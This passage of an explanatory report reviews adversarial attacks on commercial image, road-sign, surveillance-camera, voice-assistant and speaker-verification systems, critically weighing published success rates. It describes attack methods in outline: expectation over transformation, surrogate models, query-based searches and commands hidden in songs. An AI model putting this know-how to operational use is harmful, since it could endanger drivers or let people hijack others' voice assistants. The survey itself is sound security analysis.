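| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 99% |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 97% |

DPAttack's successful attacks took about 20 queries on average with the smaller budget and 16 with the larger one. A version with a fixed block size needed fewer queries on Tencent's service, with a median of 10, but succeeded 67% of the time with the smaller budget. At Google's 2019 price, 20 queries would cost three cents.

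The researchers attacked the services themselves, so these results already include any effects of encoding and resizing. The coarse blocks in the starting direction may help the perturbation survive those steps. The attack did better on the commercial services than in the laboratory, where it fooled ResNet-50 on only 55% of images with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 50 queries.

Its success rate was even lower, 39.5%, against a version of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. With 1,000 queries, the rate rose to 78.5%, compared with 97.5% for ResNet-50. The CLIP test used a different, harder set of photographs, which may explain part of the gap.

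A looser definition of success is a likelier explanation than Google's service being so much easier to fool than an undefended public network. Such a large difference would be surprising, especially since Brendel and colleagues found Clarifai's models harder to fool than an undefended public network. Under the paper's general definition, an attack succeeds if the top label differs from the correct one. Suppose a service labels a photograph "Dog" with a score of 0.95 and "Golden retriever" with 0.94. A tiny perturbation could reverse the order, and a rule based only on the top label would count this as a success even though both labels are still right. The rule that Mao and colleagues used would count it as a failure.

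Repeated attempts also raise the success rate considerably. Mao and colleagues sent each finished image without using the service's answer to improve it, while DPAttack can keep adjusting its image until the label changes. The average success rate against Google in the transfer study was 23%. If every attempt independently had that chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. Attempts on the same photograph are not independent, so the real benefit is smaller, but 20 tries can still make a weak attack appear effective.

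The size of the perturbation explains some of the remaining gap. DPAttack's success rate on Tencent's service rose from 75% to 97% when the perturbation budget doubled. The averages in the transfer study include several algorithms designed to make very small changes. The two studies also used different photographs, and the only services they both tested were Google's and Baidu's.

Changing the top label may not be enough to get an image past a content filter. If the filter blocks any image with a high score for nudity, the attacker has to bring that score below the threshold, whatever the top label is. The tests that Bhagoji and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran on moderation models are therefore better evidence about this risk than the results on general labelling services, but they are smaller or allow much larger changes, and they date from 2018 and 2019.

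## Do attacks on cameras work outside the laboratory?

An attacker who wants to fool a camera has to alter the object in front of it, such as a road sign, a car or a shirt, and cannot control how the camera turns that object into pixels.

### What a camera does to a perturbation

A camera records less detail from a sign that is farther away. A sign 60 cm wide might be 300 pixels across in a close photograph and 20 in a distant one, where each pixel covers an area 3 cm wide and any finer detail in the print disappears. A sideways view squashes the pattern, and sun, shade and headlights change its colours.

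Printers also introduce errors, because they can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* by measuring how far each colour in their pattern was from the nearest printable one and adding up the differences. A high total means the print will probably not match the design.

Attackers can partly make up for these losses by using bolder patterns. People expect a car wrap or a shirt to be colourful, so many physical attacks don't need to keep their perturbations small. Attackers have less freedom with road signs. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, point out that the norms usually used to measure perturbations are a poor guide to what people notice. A small red circle on a white sign stands out more than a pale grey one, even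 though its L2 norm can be smaller. They therefore used only shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage.

Most of these cameras feed an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The system ignores boxes whose score is below a threshold. A hiding attack lowers a real object's score below that threshold, while an appearing attack makes the detector report an object that isn't there. Video gives the detector many chances to identify an object correctly. At 20 frames a second, a car that approaches a sign for four seconds takes 80 pictures of it, each from a slightly different position.

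### Optimising over random transformations

The usual way to make a perturbation survive all this is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker optimises the average result over many simulated views instead of the result for one image. For a targeted attack, Morgulis and colleagues write the problem as

minimise E[ L(θ, t(x′), y′) ] while keeping E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

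L, θ, x and x′ mean the same as in the FGSM formula, and y′ is the label the attacker wants. Each t is a random transformation, such as a change of angle, size or brightness, and E is the average over all of them. The function d measures how different the original and altered images look after the same transformation.

Suppose an attacker wants to hide a stop sign from a detector that reports a sign when its score is above 0.5. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.9 in four other views, for an average of 0.74. Pattern B lowers it to 0.4 in all five views. An attacker who optimized for only the straight-ahead image would choose A. With EOT, the attacker would minimize the average score and choose B, which hides the sign in every view.

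At each step, the attacker applies a batch of random transformations to the current image, computes the gradient for each result and uses the average to update the image. Xie and colleagues' random resizing works in a similar way, although they used it to improve transfer between models. Earlier work on road signs used a fixed set of transformations, but Morgulis and colleagues drew 32 new ones at every step, so a run of 3,000 steps covered 96,000 simulated views. They also simulated lighting more realistically, by multiplying an image's brightness instead of adding a constant to every colour.

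EOT prepares a pattern only for the conditions that the attacker simulates, and it needs a model that the attacker can run many times. Attackers can't get gradients from a camera in a car or on a pole, and querying it by driving past is very slow. They therefore usually build the pattern on public models and hope that it transfers.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the car-electronics company Harman, attacked the sign-recognition system of one production car. They generated about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, showed them on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. They ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to make the signs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of views. The researchers chose the final signs from these by hand, printed them at full size and set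 them up along a test track.

Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the wrong speed limit they intended, or if the recognition system froze for about a minute. They counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it.

The 40% applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection, but a real attacker could select signs in the same way and would need only one that works. Before the experiment, the researchers had guessed that fewer than 5% of signs would transfer.

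In 2020 the security company McAfee reported a similar result with a much cruder change. A strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the driver-assistance camera in some 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph.

Each of these tests covered a single recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They reproduced three published hiding attacks that had transferred between public models in physical tests, and built each one on two surrogate detectors. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph signs. One car recognised both kinds of sign, one only stop signs and two only speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The researchers tested each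 combination three times.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked, and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. One of the three attacks had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here. Poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the failures, because the reproduced attacks fooled the models they were built on about as often as the originals had, or more often.

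Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs was one major reason. They tested for this by showing each car a sign for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign after a single detection.

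Suppose that the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and remember the sign, and that the attack works in stretch i with probability fᵢ. Then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

If the probability of success in each of five stretches is 0.5, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%. Earlier papers usually averaged over distances instead, which conceals weak stretches. For example, one hiding attack fooled a detector in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters when the attacker has the detector's weights.

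| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Whole approach, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When Wang and colleagues transferred the same three attacks to six public detectors, the average was 39.1% over frames and 12.6% over the whole approach.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. The only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. The cars' models probably also differ from the public surrogates in ways that hinder transfer. The formula treats the stretches as independent, but a pattern that fools a car at 20 metres is more likely than usual to fool it at 15.

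The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, so a 50-metre approach took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph it would take less than four. If an attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, the formula gives a success rate of 9% at 5 mph and 67% at 30 mph.

Wang and colleagues tried one design for each combination of attack, surrogate and sign, so their 6.67% is a better guide to how well published attacks work on an unfamiliar car. The 40% from the earlier track test is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve against one particular car, because Morgulis and colleagues picked the most promising of 1,500 designs.

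Researchers have tried many methods besides printed patches. Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone's 2026 survey of vehicle vision covers attacks on cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026), the survey's examples include using a flashlight to make a 30 km/h sign read as 80.

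### Patterned cars and number plates

Hiding a whole car is harder than hiding a sign, because a car has a distinctive shape and many recognisable parts. Di and colleagues used a computer model of a car to design a pattern that would fool YOLOv3, an older version of a popular family of detectors. They then printed the pattern as a wrap for a different car, a Peugeot 307, photographed the car outdoors with and without the wrap, and ran the 394 photographs through six public detectors.

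The table shows how often each detector missed the car. A dash means that the paper gives no simulated result.

| Detector | Real car, plain | Real car, wrapped | Simulated car, plain | Simulated car, patterned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% | 28.8% | 59.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7% | 10.5% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| YOLO11 | 4.4% | 7.4% | – | – |
| RT-DETR | 0% | 2.5% | 13.1% | 63.3% |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% | – | – |
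| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% | – | – |

RT-DETR had the largest gap between simulation and reality. The pattern raised its miss rate by 50 percentage points on the simulated car but by only 2.5 on the real one. Two detectors missed the wrapped car less often than the plain one. The researchers took the two sets of photographs a week apart, so differences of a few points may come from the weather or the camera's position.

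Di and colleagues found that detectors often recognised the car by its wheels, windows and headlights, which the researchers had to leave uncovered. In evening light YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time, probably because the camera recorded less of the pattern's detail and the detector relied more on the car's outline. The wrap seemed to work better from above, where the patterned roof filled most of the view. Detectors labelled the car as a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone in drone photographs, but there were only 26 of them.

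Attackers can also target software that reads number plates. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested a printed border around a plate against an open-source plate reader whose weights they had. The border reduced correct readings by 49.2% overall and by 60% in full sun. A second border, meant to make the software output a different plate number, succeeded 13.8% of the time.

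At night, with a camera flash, the first border increased correct readings by 35%. Plates reflect a flash strongly, so the characters were easy to read once the software had found the plate, and the border seems to have helped the software find it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed the borders for one plate, one car and one plate reader, and did not test them on commercial systems because of the potential for harm.

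### The noRecognition car

In August 2026 a similar attempt on a Flock Safety surveillance camera got wide press coverage. Flock is a US company whose roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles and check their plates against police databases. The company says its system can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage and other visible details, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026).

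The pattern came from noRecognition, a project by the cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen, who also sells clothing with patterns like it. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a program that tests a pattern on detection software and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object underneath. Swearingen says he ran about 31 million tests in a year. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that the tests were digital. In effect, this was a query-based attack on public models, followed by an attempt to transfer the result to Flock's camera.

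Swearingen also says that his patterns defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. TechSpot reports that these include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's police body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The patterns may not work against the finished products, whose makers may have trained the software on different pictures, used a different threshold or added further checks. His claim also does not mean that one pattern beat all 11 detectors. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me", but that he was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once.

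On 7 August, at the hacker conference Def Con in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the YouTube car channel Donut Media drove a patterned 2009 Toyota Yaris past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch. Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. He said the pattern covered the car's body and left the number plate visible. Carscoops wrote more cautiously that the camera had "apparently" failed to classify the car, and noted that this was a single test.

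Donut Media's video, which came out later, showed a weaker result. According to Carscoops (2026), the camera still detected the Yaris when the pattern covered only the body, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

The table separates what the team observed on the camera from what Swearingen says.

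| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The camera was over 90% confident that the plain Yaris was a vehicle | Donut Media's video, as Carscoops describes it |
| It still detected the car with only the body covered | The same video |
| It did not trigger with the body and windows covered | The same video |
| It saves no photo if its confidence is below 75% | Swearingen's statement |
| About 31 million digital tests | Swearingen's count |
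| All 11 open-source detectors defeated | Swearingen's statement |

The result with covered windows is evidence that someone can stop a Flock camera from triggering. But it doesn't show that the pattern was responsible, because windows are among the features that help a detector recognise a car. Covering the same car, windows included, in plain or randomly patterned vinyl would show how much the designed pattern adds.

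Other researchers would find the work hard to check. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that the published material includes little about how the patterns work. Swearingen also keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera companies can't train their models on them. This is a sensible precaution if they work, but it also prevents outsiders from testing them.

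### Clothing

Clothing is harder to use for an attack than a car because it folds and moves with the wearer. In 2019, engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium made a colourful printed patch that hid its wearer from a detector (Tangermann, 2019, *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI*). More recently, a 404 Media reporter tested a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert in front of a demonstration camera (*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*). The label "PERSON" disappeared whenever the reporter held the shirt up and came back when the reporter took it away. Repeating the comparison under the same conditions gives better evidence than a single pass, but the reporter used only one camera at close range and held the shirt flat instead of wearing it.

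Detecting a person is also a different problem from recognising a face, as Swearingen discusses on Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. A shirt that stops a detector from finding a body leaves the face uncovered, so a system that looks for faces directly may still match it.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier worries that clothing sold to defeat facial recognition is "mostly security theater", which makes people feel protected without protecting them. He argues that there is no reason to trust such products without serious testing, and that even a tested one could stop working when the software changes. He posted this the day before the Def Con test and was writing about such clothing in general, not about noRecognition. The demonstrations with the Yaris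 and Weckert's shirt answer only a small part of his objection, because they show that a pattern or covering can affect a particular camera, but not how often it would do so in normal use or how long the effect would last.

### From a demonstration to a dependable attack

A few successes are weak evidence of how often an attack works. An attack with a true success rate of 37% has about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row. To be 95% confident that an attack works more than 90% of the time, a tester would need 29 successes in a row. Those trials would also have to cover the distances, angles and lighting that the attacker expects to meet, because 29 successes on one sunny afternoon would not show whether the attack works at night.

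The attack would then have to work on other devices. Two cameras of the same model may run different software versions, and a company can update the software without telling anyone. Someone attacking an online classifier can check whether an input still works by sending it again, but a person walking or driving past a surveillance camera usually doesn't see the result and may go on relying on a pattern that stopped working months ago.

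How reliable an attack has to be also depends on its purpose. A driver who wants to avoid being tracked has to fool every camera on the route. If the attack has a 90% chance of fooling each of ten cameras, and the results are independent, the driver would get past all ten only about 35% of the time. Someone who alters a road sign to cause trouble has an easier task, because many cars will pass it and only one has to misread it. Whether a misreading causes harm then depends on if the car acts on it or only displays it, and if the driver notices.

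## How well do the attacks work on speech and voice recognition?

In an over-the-air attack, the attacker plays an altered sound through a loudspeaker to the target's microphone, such as the one in a smart speaker. The attacker can't control exactly what the device records, just like someone who drives a patterned car past a camera. Audio attackers can sometimes avoid this problem by uploading a file instead.

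The attacks target several kinds of systems. Transcription systems turn speech into text, and voice assistants act on the text, usually after detecting a wake word such as "Okay Google". Speaker identification picks a speaker from a list of enrolled people, while speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to one particular person. Music-matching systems check uploads for copyrighted songs.

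### How audio differs from images

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second, and an attacker can add a perturbation to them just as they can to pixels. According to *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a modern transcription system first filters the recording and computes a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. A neural network processes the spectrogram, and a decoder turns the network's output into words.

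A speech recognizer outputs a sequence of words rather than one label from a fixed list. An untargeted attack can succeed by changing "down" to "done", but that doesn't help an attacker who wants a voice assistant to open a door. That attacker needs a targeted attack that produces every word of the command.

Transcription systems can also return nothing. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's image service labelled a blend of a cat and a dog "cat" with 89% confidence, while Google's transcription service gave no output for a mix of recordings of "stop" and "backward". Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump follow the boundary between two labels, but two words may have no shared boundary, and an attacker who gets no transcription doesn't know how to change the audio next.

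Transfer is also harder for audio than for images. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a surrogate on about 5,100 queries to Google's transcription service. Of the four commands they hid in adversarial examples built on that surrogate, only one worked against the service and none worked on a Google Home speaker. Papernot and colleagues' attacks on digit classifiers transferred well after only 800 queries.

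Playing the audio aloud in a room makes an attack even harder. The microphone picks up the sound directly from the loudspeaker, then its echoes off the walls and furniture. An echo that travels 3.4 metres farther arrives about 10 milliseconds late, or 160 values at the usual rate of 16,000 per second. A perturbation that depends on exact values therefore overlaps with delayed copies of itself, and background noise covers its quieter parts.

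### Measuring how loud a perturbation is

Audio researchers usually report the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, which compares the power of the original recording x with that of the perturbation δ:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂² )

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB, the perturbation has one hundredth of the original audio's power, or one tenth of its amplitude. At 10 dB it has one tenth of the power, and at 0 dB the two have equal power.

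SNR is only a rough guide to what people notice. It averages over the whole clip, so a two-second perturbation in a 20-second song scores about 10 dB higher than the same perturbation in a two-second clip. It also doesn't measure how well the perturbation blends in. Chen, Yuan and colleagues mixed a spoken command into a song and compared the result with an adversarial example of almost the same SNR. In a listening test, 60% of people could identify the spoken command, but nobody could identify the one in the adversarial example.

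### Devil's Whisper: commands hidden in songs

Chen, Yuan and colleagues wanted to play a song that sounds ordinary to people but that an assistant transcribes as a command. Their attack, also called Devil's Whisper, works like this:

1. Generate recordings of the command with text-to-speech software, using several voices, then add noise or change the speed.
2. Send the recordings to the target's transcription service and keep those it transcribes correctly, normally with high confidence.
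3. Train a small surrogate on these recordings and about seven hours of public speech.
4. Alter a song so that both this surrogate and a larger open-source model transcribe it as the command.
5. Try the most promising results on the target.

Building a surrogate took about 1,500 queries of roughly 25 seconds each. The attack combines a small model that imitates the target with a large one that recognises speech better. Leaving out either part made the attack less effective. Without the target's answers, for example, only one of four test commands worked on Google's service.

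The main test, in October 2019, used ten commands per platform, including "Okay Google, navigate to my home" and "Echo, open my door". When the researchers uploaded the audio files, all ten commands worked on the services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, but only four worked on Amazon's. The Amazon service also failed to transcribe some of the unhidden commands.

Over the air, 39 of 40 commands worked on Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft's Cortana and the Amazon Echo. The paper's figure of 98% also includes a simulated IBM device. The songs played at 65 to 75 dB, about as loud as conversation or music in a living room. One command worked on an Echo from two metres away, and one worked on Cortana from 50 centimetres.

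The commands for these devices included the wake word, so the songs could activate an assistant that was not already listening and give it instructions.

The researchers also checked whether the optimisation was necessary by mixing plain spoken commands into the same songs at about the same SNR as the adversarial examples. Seven of the eight commands never worked. When the researchers made the spoken commands loud enough to work about as often as the adversarial examples, listeners could usually tell that someone was talking. This is a better control than most image studies have, because it shows that the attack does more than hide quiet speech under music.

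### Attacks that see only the transcription

Devil's Whisper uses the target's confidence scores to choose its training recordings. Occam, an attack from 2021, needs only the final transcription. It uses an evolutionary search, generating many candidate perturbations and building on the best ones. When Fang and colleagues reran it on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, all ten of their test commands worked on all four. But each adversarial example took about 30,000 queries, and the average SNR was only 12.5 dB.

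PhantomSound, the attack by Guo, Chen and colleagues, uses fewer queries by approaching the target command in small steps. It adds speech fragments of 50 to 300 milliseconds and keeps each one that brings the transcription closer, letter by letter, to the target. To get from "stop" to "backward", for example, it might pass through "stopwhat", "stalk what" and "back what". Each step gives a real transcription, which avoids empty answers. The attack then makes the perturbation quieter using a gradient estimated from labels alone, and it reuses each estimate for several steps to save queries.

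Untargeted attacks took about 300 queries each. Targeted attacks took about 1,500 and succeeded 68% of the time. The method could turn "turn right" into "turn left" on all four services tested, but it could not turn "call mom" into "call 911" on Google's or IBM's. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't substantially change long sentences.

PhantomSound is meant for an unusual situation in which the attacker records someone giving a command, prepares a perturbation, and plays it when the person gives the same command again. Since the attacker can't time this perfectly, the attack optimises the average result over four delays, 100 milliseconds apart, much as EOT averages over camera views. This helped only partly, and the success rate still fell steadily as the timing got worse. The perturbation also depends on the voice. A targeted perturbation made for one man worked on more than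 half of the other men tested, but on fewer than 40% of the women.

Preparing a targeted perturbation took about 10 to 35 minutes on three of the services and nine hours on Amazon's, which responded slowly. An attacker could therefore target someone who repeats a command later the same day, but not someone who gives it only once.

To test real devices, the researchers played complete altered recordings that had already worked as files. The targeted attack succeeded on 11 of 25 plays on Google Home, 12 on Google Assistant, and 16 each on Cortana and the Echo. Attacks succeeded less often when the researchers played only the perturbation while a person spoke, which is the situation the attack was designed for. Even untargeted attacks then worked only about 45% of the time.

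### ZQ-Attack: no queries at all

Fang and colleagues' own method, ZQ-Attack, sends nothing to the target while it prepares the audio. Instead, it uses four public speech recognition models as surrogates, two built on convolutional networks and two on transformers. It mixes a synthetic recording of the command into a song, trying different positions to find the lowest volume at which all four surrogates transcribe the command correctly. It then goes through the surrogates in random order, adjusting the added sound for each one while taking account of the changes made for earlier ones.

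Instead of one budget for the whole clip, ZQ-Attack limits each value of the perturbation to a fixed fraction of the song's value at that moment:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε · |xᵢ|

The perturbation can be loud only where the song is also loud, and so more likely to cover it. Preparing an example takes about ten minutes on one graphics card.

All ten commands worked on the same four services as in the Occam test, with an average SNR of 21.9 dB. A second set of 20 commands also worked on all four. The ten original commands all worked over the air on both Siri and Alexa, with an average SNR of 15.8 dB. The attack needed its variety of surrogates, since the average success rate was 81% with only one.

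These results are remarkable given how badly earlier attacks transferred between speech models. One possible reason is that the perturbation starts out as real speech. Fang and colleagues noticed that more accurate recognisers seemed easier to fool, and suggest that such recognisers are better at picking up faint features. A good recogniser may simply detect quiet speech that people miss under the music. The control used for Devil's Whisper, a plain mixture of song and speech at the same SNR, is the way to separate this from a true adversarial effect.

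### What the success rates count

The over-the-air success rates can be much higher than the chance that playing a sound once will work. For ZQ-Attack, the researchers made ten examples of each command, played each one up to three times, and counted the command as a success if any of those 30 plays worked. If the plays are independent, an attack that works on one play in ten would pass this test 96% of the time.

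Fang and colleagues also report that, on average, 6.6 of the ten examples for each command worked within three plays. The success rate for a single play is therefore probably between about 30%, if every example was equally good, and 66%, if each example either always worked or never did. That is high for an attacker who has never tested the target, but the attack would still often fail.

Devil's Whisper used a slightly stricter test, in which an example had to work at least twice in up to 30 plays. The researchers also measured how often each command worked, and 38 of the 50 succeeded on more than a third of plays. Guo, Chen and colleagues counted individual plays instead. Their table lists 11 successful plays out of 25 for PhantomSound on Google Home beside 9 successful commands out of 10 for Devil's Whisper, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

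The next table keeps these measures apart.

| Attack | Queries | Commands that worked as files | Over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper (2020) | About 1,500 per surrogate | 10 of 10 on Google, Microsoft and IBM; 4 of 10 on Amazon | 39 of 40 commands, each working at least twice in up to 30 plays |
| Occam (2021, rerun in 2024) | About 30,000 per example | 10 of 10 on four services | Not tested in the rerun |
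| PhantomSound (2023) | About 1,500 per targeted example | 68% of targeted attacks | 55 of 100 plays |
| ZQ-Attack (2024) | None | 10 of 10 on four services | 20 of 20 commands, each working at least once in up to 30 plays |

As with altered road signs, a low success rate per play can be enough for an attacker who reaches many targets, for example by putting a command in an online video. An attacker who has only one chance to open a particular door needs a high success rate.

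The physical conditions were also easy. The ZQ-Attack tests took place in a quiet office with the loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the device. The PhantomSound tests took place in an apartment, a laboratory and an outdoor location. Success fell with distance, and background noise interfered. Making the perturbation louder could compensate, but also made it easier to notice.

### What people noticed

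A hidden command can avoid suspicion by sounding like ordinary music, or it can sound odd but be impossible to understand. The attacks have been much better at making commands hard to understand than at making them sound like ordinary music. In both listening tests below, people said whether a clip sounded normal, noisy or like music with someone talking. The last column shows how often they recognised the command after a second listen. Devil's Whisper counted a command as recognised if the listener got more than half the words.

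| Audio | Normal | Noisy | Talking | Command recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper | 17.5% | 66.4% | 16.1% | 1.4% |
| Song with a plain spoken command | 2.9% | 3.2% | 93.9% | 64.7% |
| ZQ-Attack, loudspeaker | 13.2% | 71.6% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| ZQ-Attack, headphones | 5.8% | 47.9% | 46.3% | 22.6% |
| Occam, loudspeaker | 5.3% | 15.8% | 78.9% | 35.8% |
| Unaltered songs, loudspeaker | 92.6% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

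The first two rows come from an online survey of 70 people, and the others from 38 people in the ZQ-Attack study. Most listeners noticed something wrong with the adversarial examples, but few understood the words. That may be enough to hide an attack in a song playing in a café, since a listener would probably blame the loudspeaker for the odd sound. The 20 volunteers who heard PhantomSound's perturbations often noticed a sound, but fewer than half called it abnormal at short range, and only about 10% did at two metres.

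Knowing the command makes it easier to hear, so the demonstration page for Devil's Whisper, *devil whisper*, asks visitors to test the clips on people who don't know what is hidden in them. This is a reasonable way to test the clips because real victims wouldn't know either. But the tests leave out the assistant's reaction, and someone who misses a hidden command may still notice when the assistant answers or the lights go out.

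Audible perturbations remain a problem in more recent work. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, says that people can typically hear over-the-air attacks, and looks for ways to make them less noticeable. Because this is a white-box study, the difficulty doesn't come only from having to guess how the target works.

### Imitating a voice

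Speaker recognition identifies people by the characteristics of their voice rather than by their words. An attacker tries to make the system accept a recording of one person as another, while people still hear the original speaker. An attacker who doesn't care what people hear can use a cloned or replayed voice instead.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, developed a score-based attack called FakeBob. A verification system gives each recording a score S(x) and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold θ. FakeBob therefore minimises

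f(x) = max( θ − S(x), −κ )

where κ is a safety margin. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the system accepts the voice. A larger κ pushes the score further past the threshold, which helps the result survive playback or transfer to another system. The attack estimates the gradient with NES, using 50 queries per step.

An outsider can see the scores but not the threshold for acceptance. To estimate the threshold, FakeBob takes a rejected recording and sets a target slightly above its score. It alters the recording until the score reaches the target, raises the target, and repeats until the system accepts the recording. The score at that point is the estimate. For one open-source system with a threshold of 1.45, the estimate was 1.47.

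FakeBob succeeded 99% of the time on open-source systems, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 dB. Those systems were fairly lenient, because the researchers had set the thresholds to accept about 10% of ordinary impostors. The result on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese system, is more convincing. The system normally accepted only 0.15% of impostors, but all of the attacks worked, after about 2,500 queries on average. The researchers tested 20 source speakers against each of five enrolled people.

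Microsoft's Azure service returned no numerical scores, so the researchers built their examples on a surrogate. Azure's identification system attributed 26% of these examples to the intended person, at an SNR of 6.8 dB. Doubling the maximum perturbation raised the success rate to 34% but lowered the SNR to 2.2 dB, which means the perturbation had more than half the power of the voice.

Azure's verification system did much better. It rejected 190 of 200 examples with the message "error, too noisy" and accepted one. The paper reports a success rate of 10% because it counts only the ten recordings that got past the noise check, but an attacker's success rate across all 200 was 0.5%.

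For the over-the-air tests, the researchers played each example in a room 10 metres long and 4 metres wide, recorded it on a phone, and sent the recording to the system. Azure's identification system accepted 70% of the examples that had already worked as files. Combined with the 26% transfer rate, that suggests an overall success rate of about 18%.

The next table shows how room conditions affected attacks on an open-source identification system. The noise tests used white noise and a distance of one metre.

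| Condition | Attack succeeded | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, up to 1 metre | 100% | 0% |
| Quiet, 2 metres | 70% | 5% |
| Quiet, 4 metres | 40% | 10% |
| Quiet, 8 metres | 10% | 32% |
| Noise at 45 dB | 75% | 5% |
| Noise at 60 dB | 57% | 30% |
| Noise at 65 dB | 20% | 40% |
| Noise at 75 dB | 2% | 97% |

Distance weakened the attack faster than it affected genuine users. Noise gave less protection than the middle column suggests, because when it was loud enough to stop most attacks, the system also rejected 40% of genuine users.

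The listening tests show a trade-off between working over the air and sounding clean. Among 108 participants, 11% heard noise in ordinary recordings, 20% in adversarial examples that failed over the air, and 85% in adversarial examples that worked over the air. The last figure comes from only three examples, but the difference is large. In a separate test of whether two recordings came from the same speaker, people judged pairs with an adversarial recording about as they judged ordinary pairs. The perturbation was therefore audible but did not clearly change whose voice they heard.

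*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) still lists room noise, echo and loss of volume over distance as weaknesses of attacks prepared as audio files. It also describes QFA2SR, a newer attack that needs no queries and was effective against commercial services and voice assistants. QFA2SR improves transfer by altering the audio in time and frequency during optimisation, much as random resizing does for images.

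### Detectors of synthetic speech

A voice login may also include a detector that tries to reject synthetic or replayed speech, so an attacker with a cloned voice has to fool both the speaker check and the detector. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes several black-box attacks on these detectors. One of them, SiFDetectCracker, alters only the silence and background noise around the speech, because some detectors rely on those parts. It succeeded more than 80% of the time, but it needs many queries and is tailored to detectors that rely on silence and background noise.

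Another attack, SiFMimicEvader, trains a surrogate to imitate the detector, as Papernot and colleagues did with digit classifiers. The survey also describes a simple signal-processing method from 2023 that got past both the voice check and the detector when played over the air. It was less effective on Wav2Vec2, a speech network trained on large amounts of audio. How well a voice system resists attack therefore depends on both its detector and its ability to tell speakers apart.

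### Hiding a song from a copyright filter

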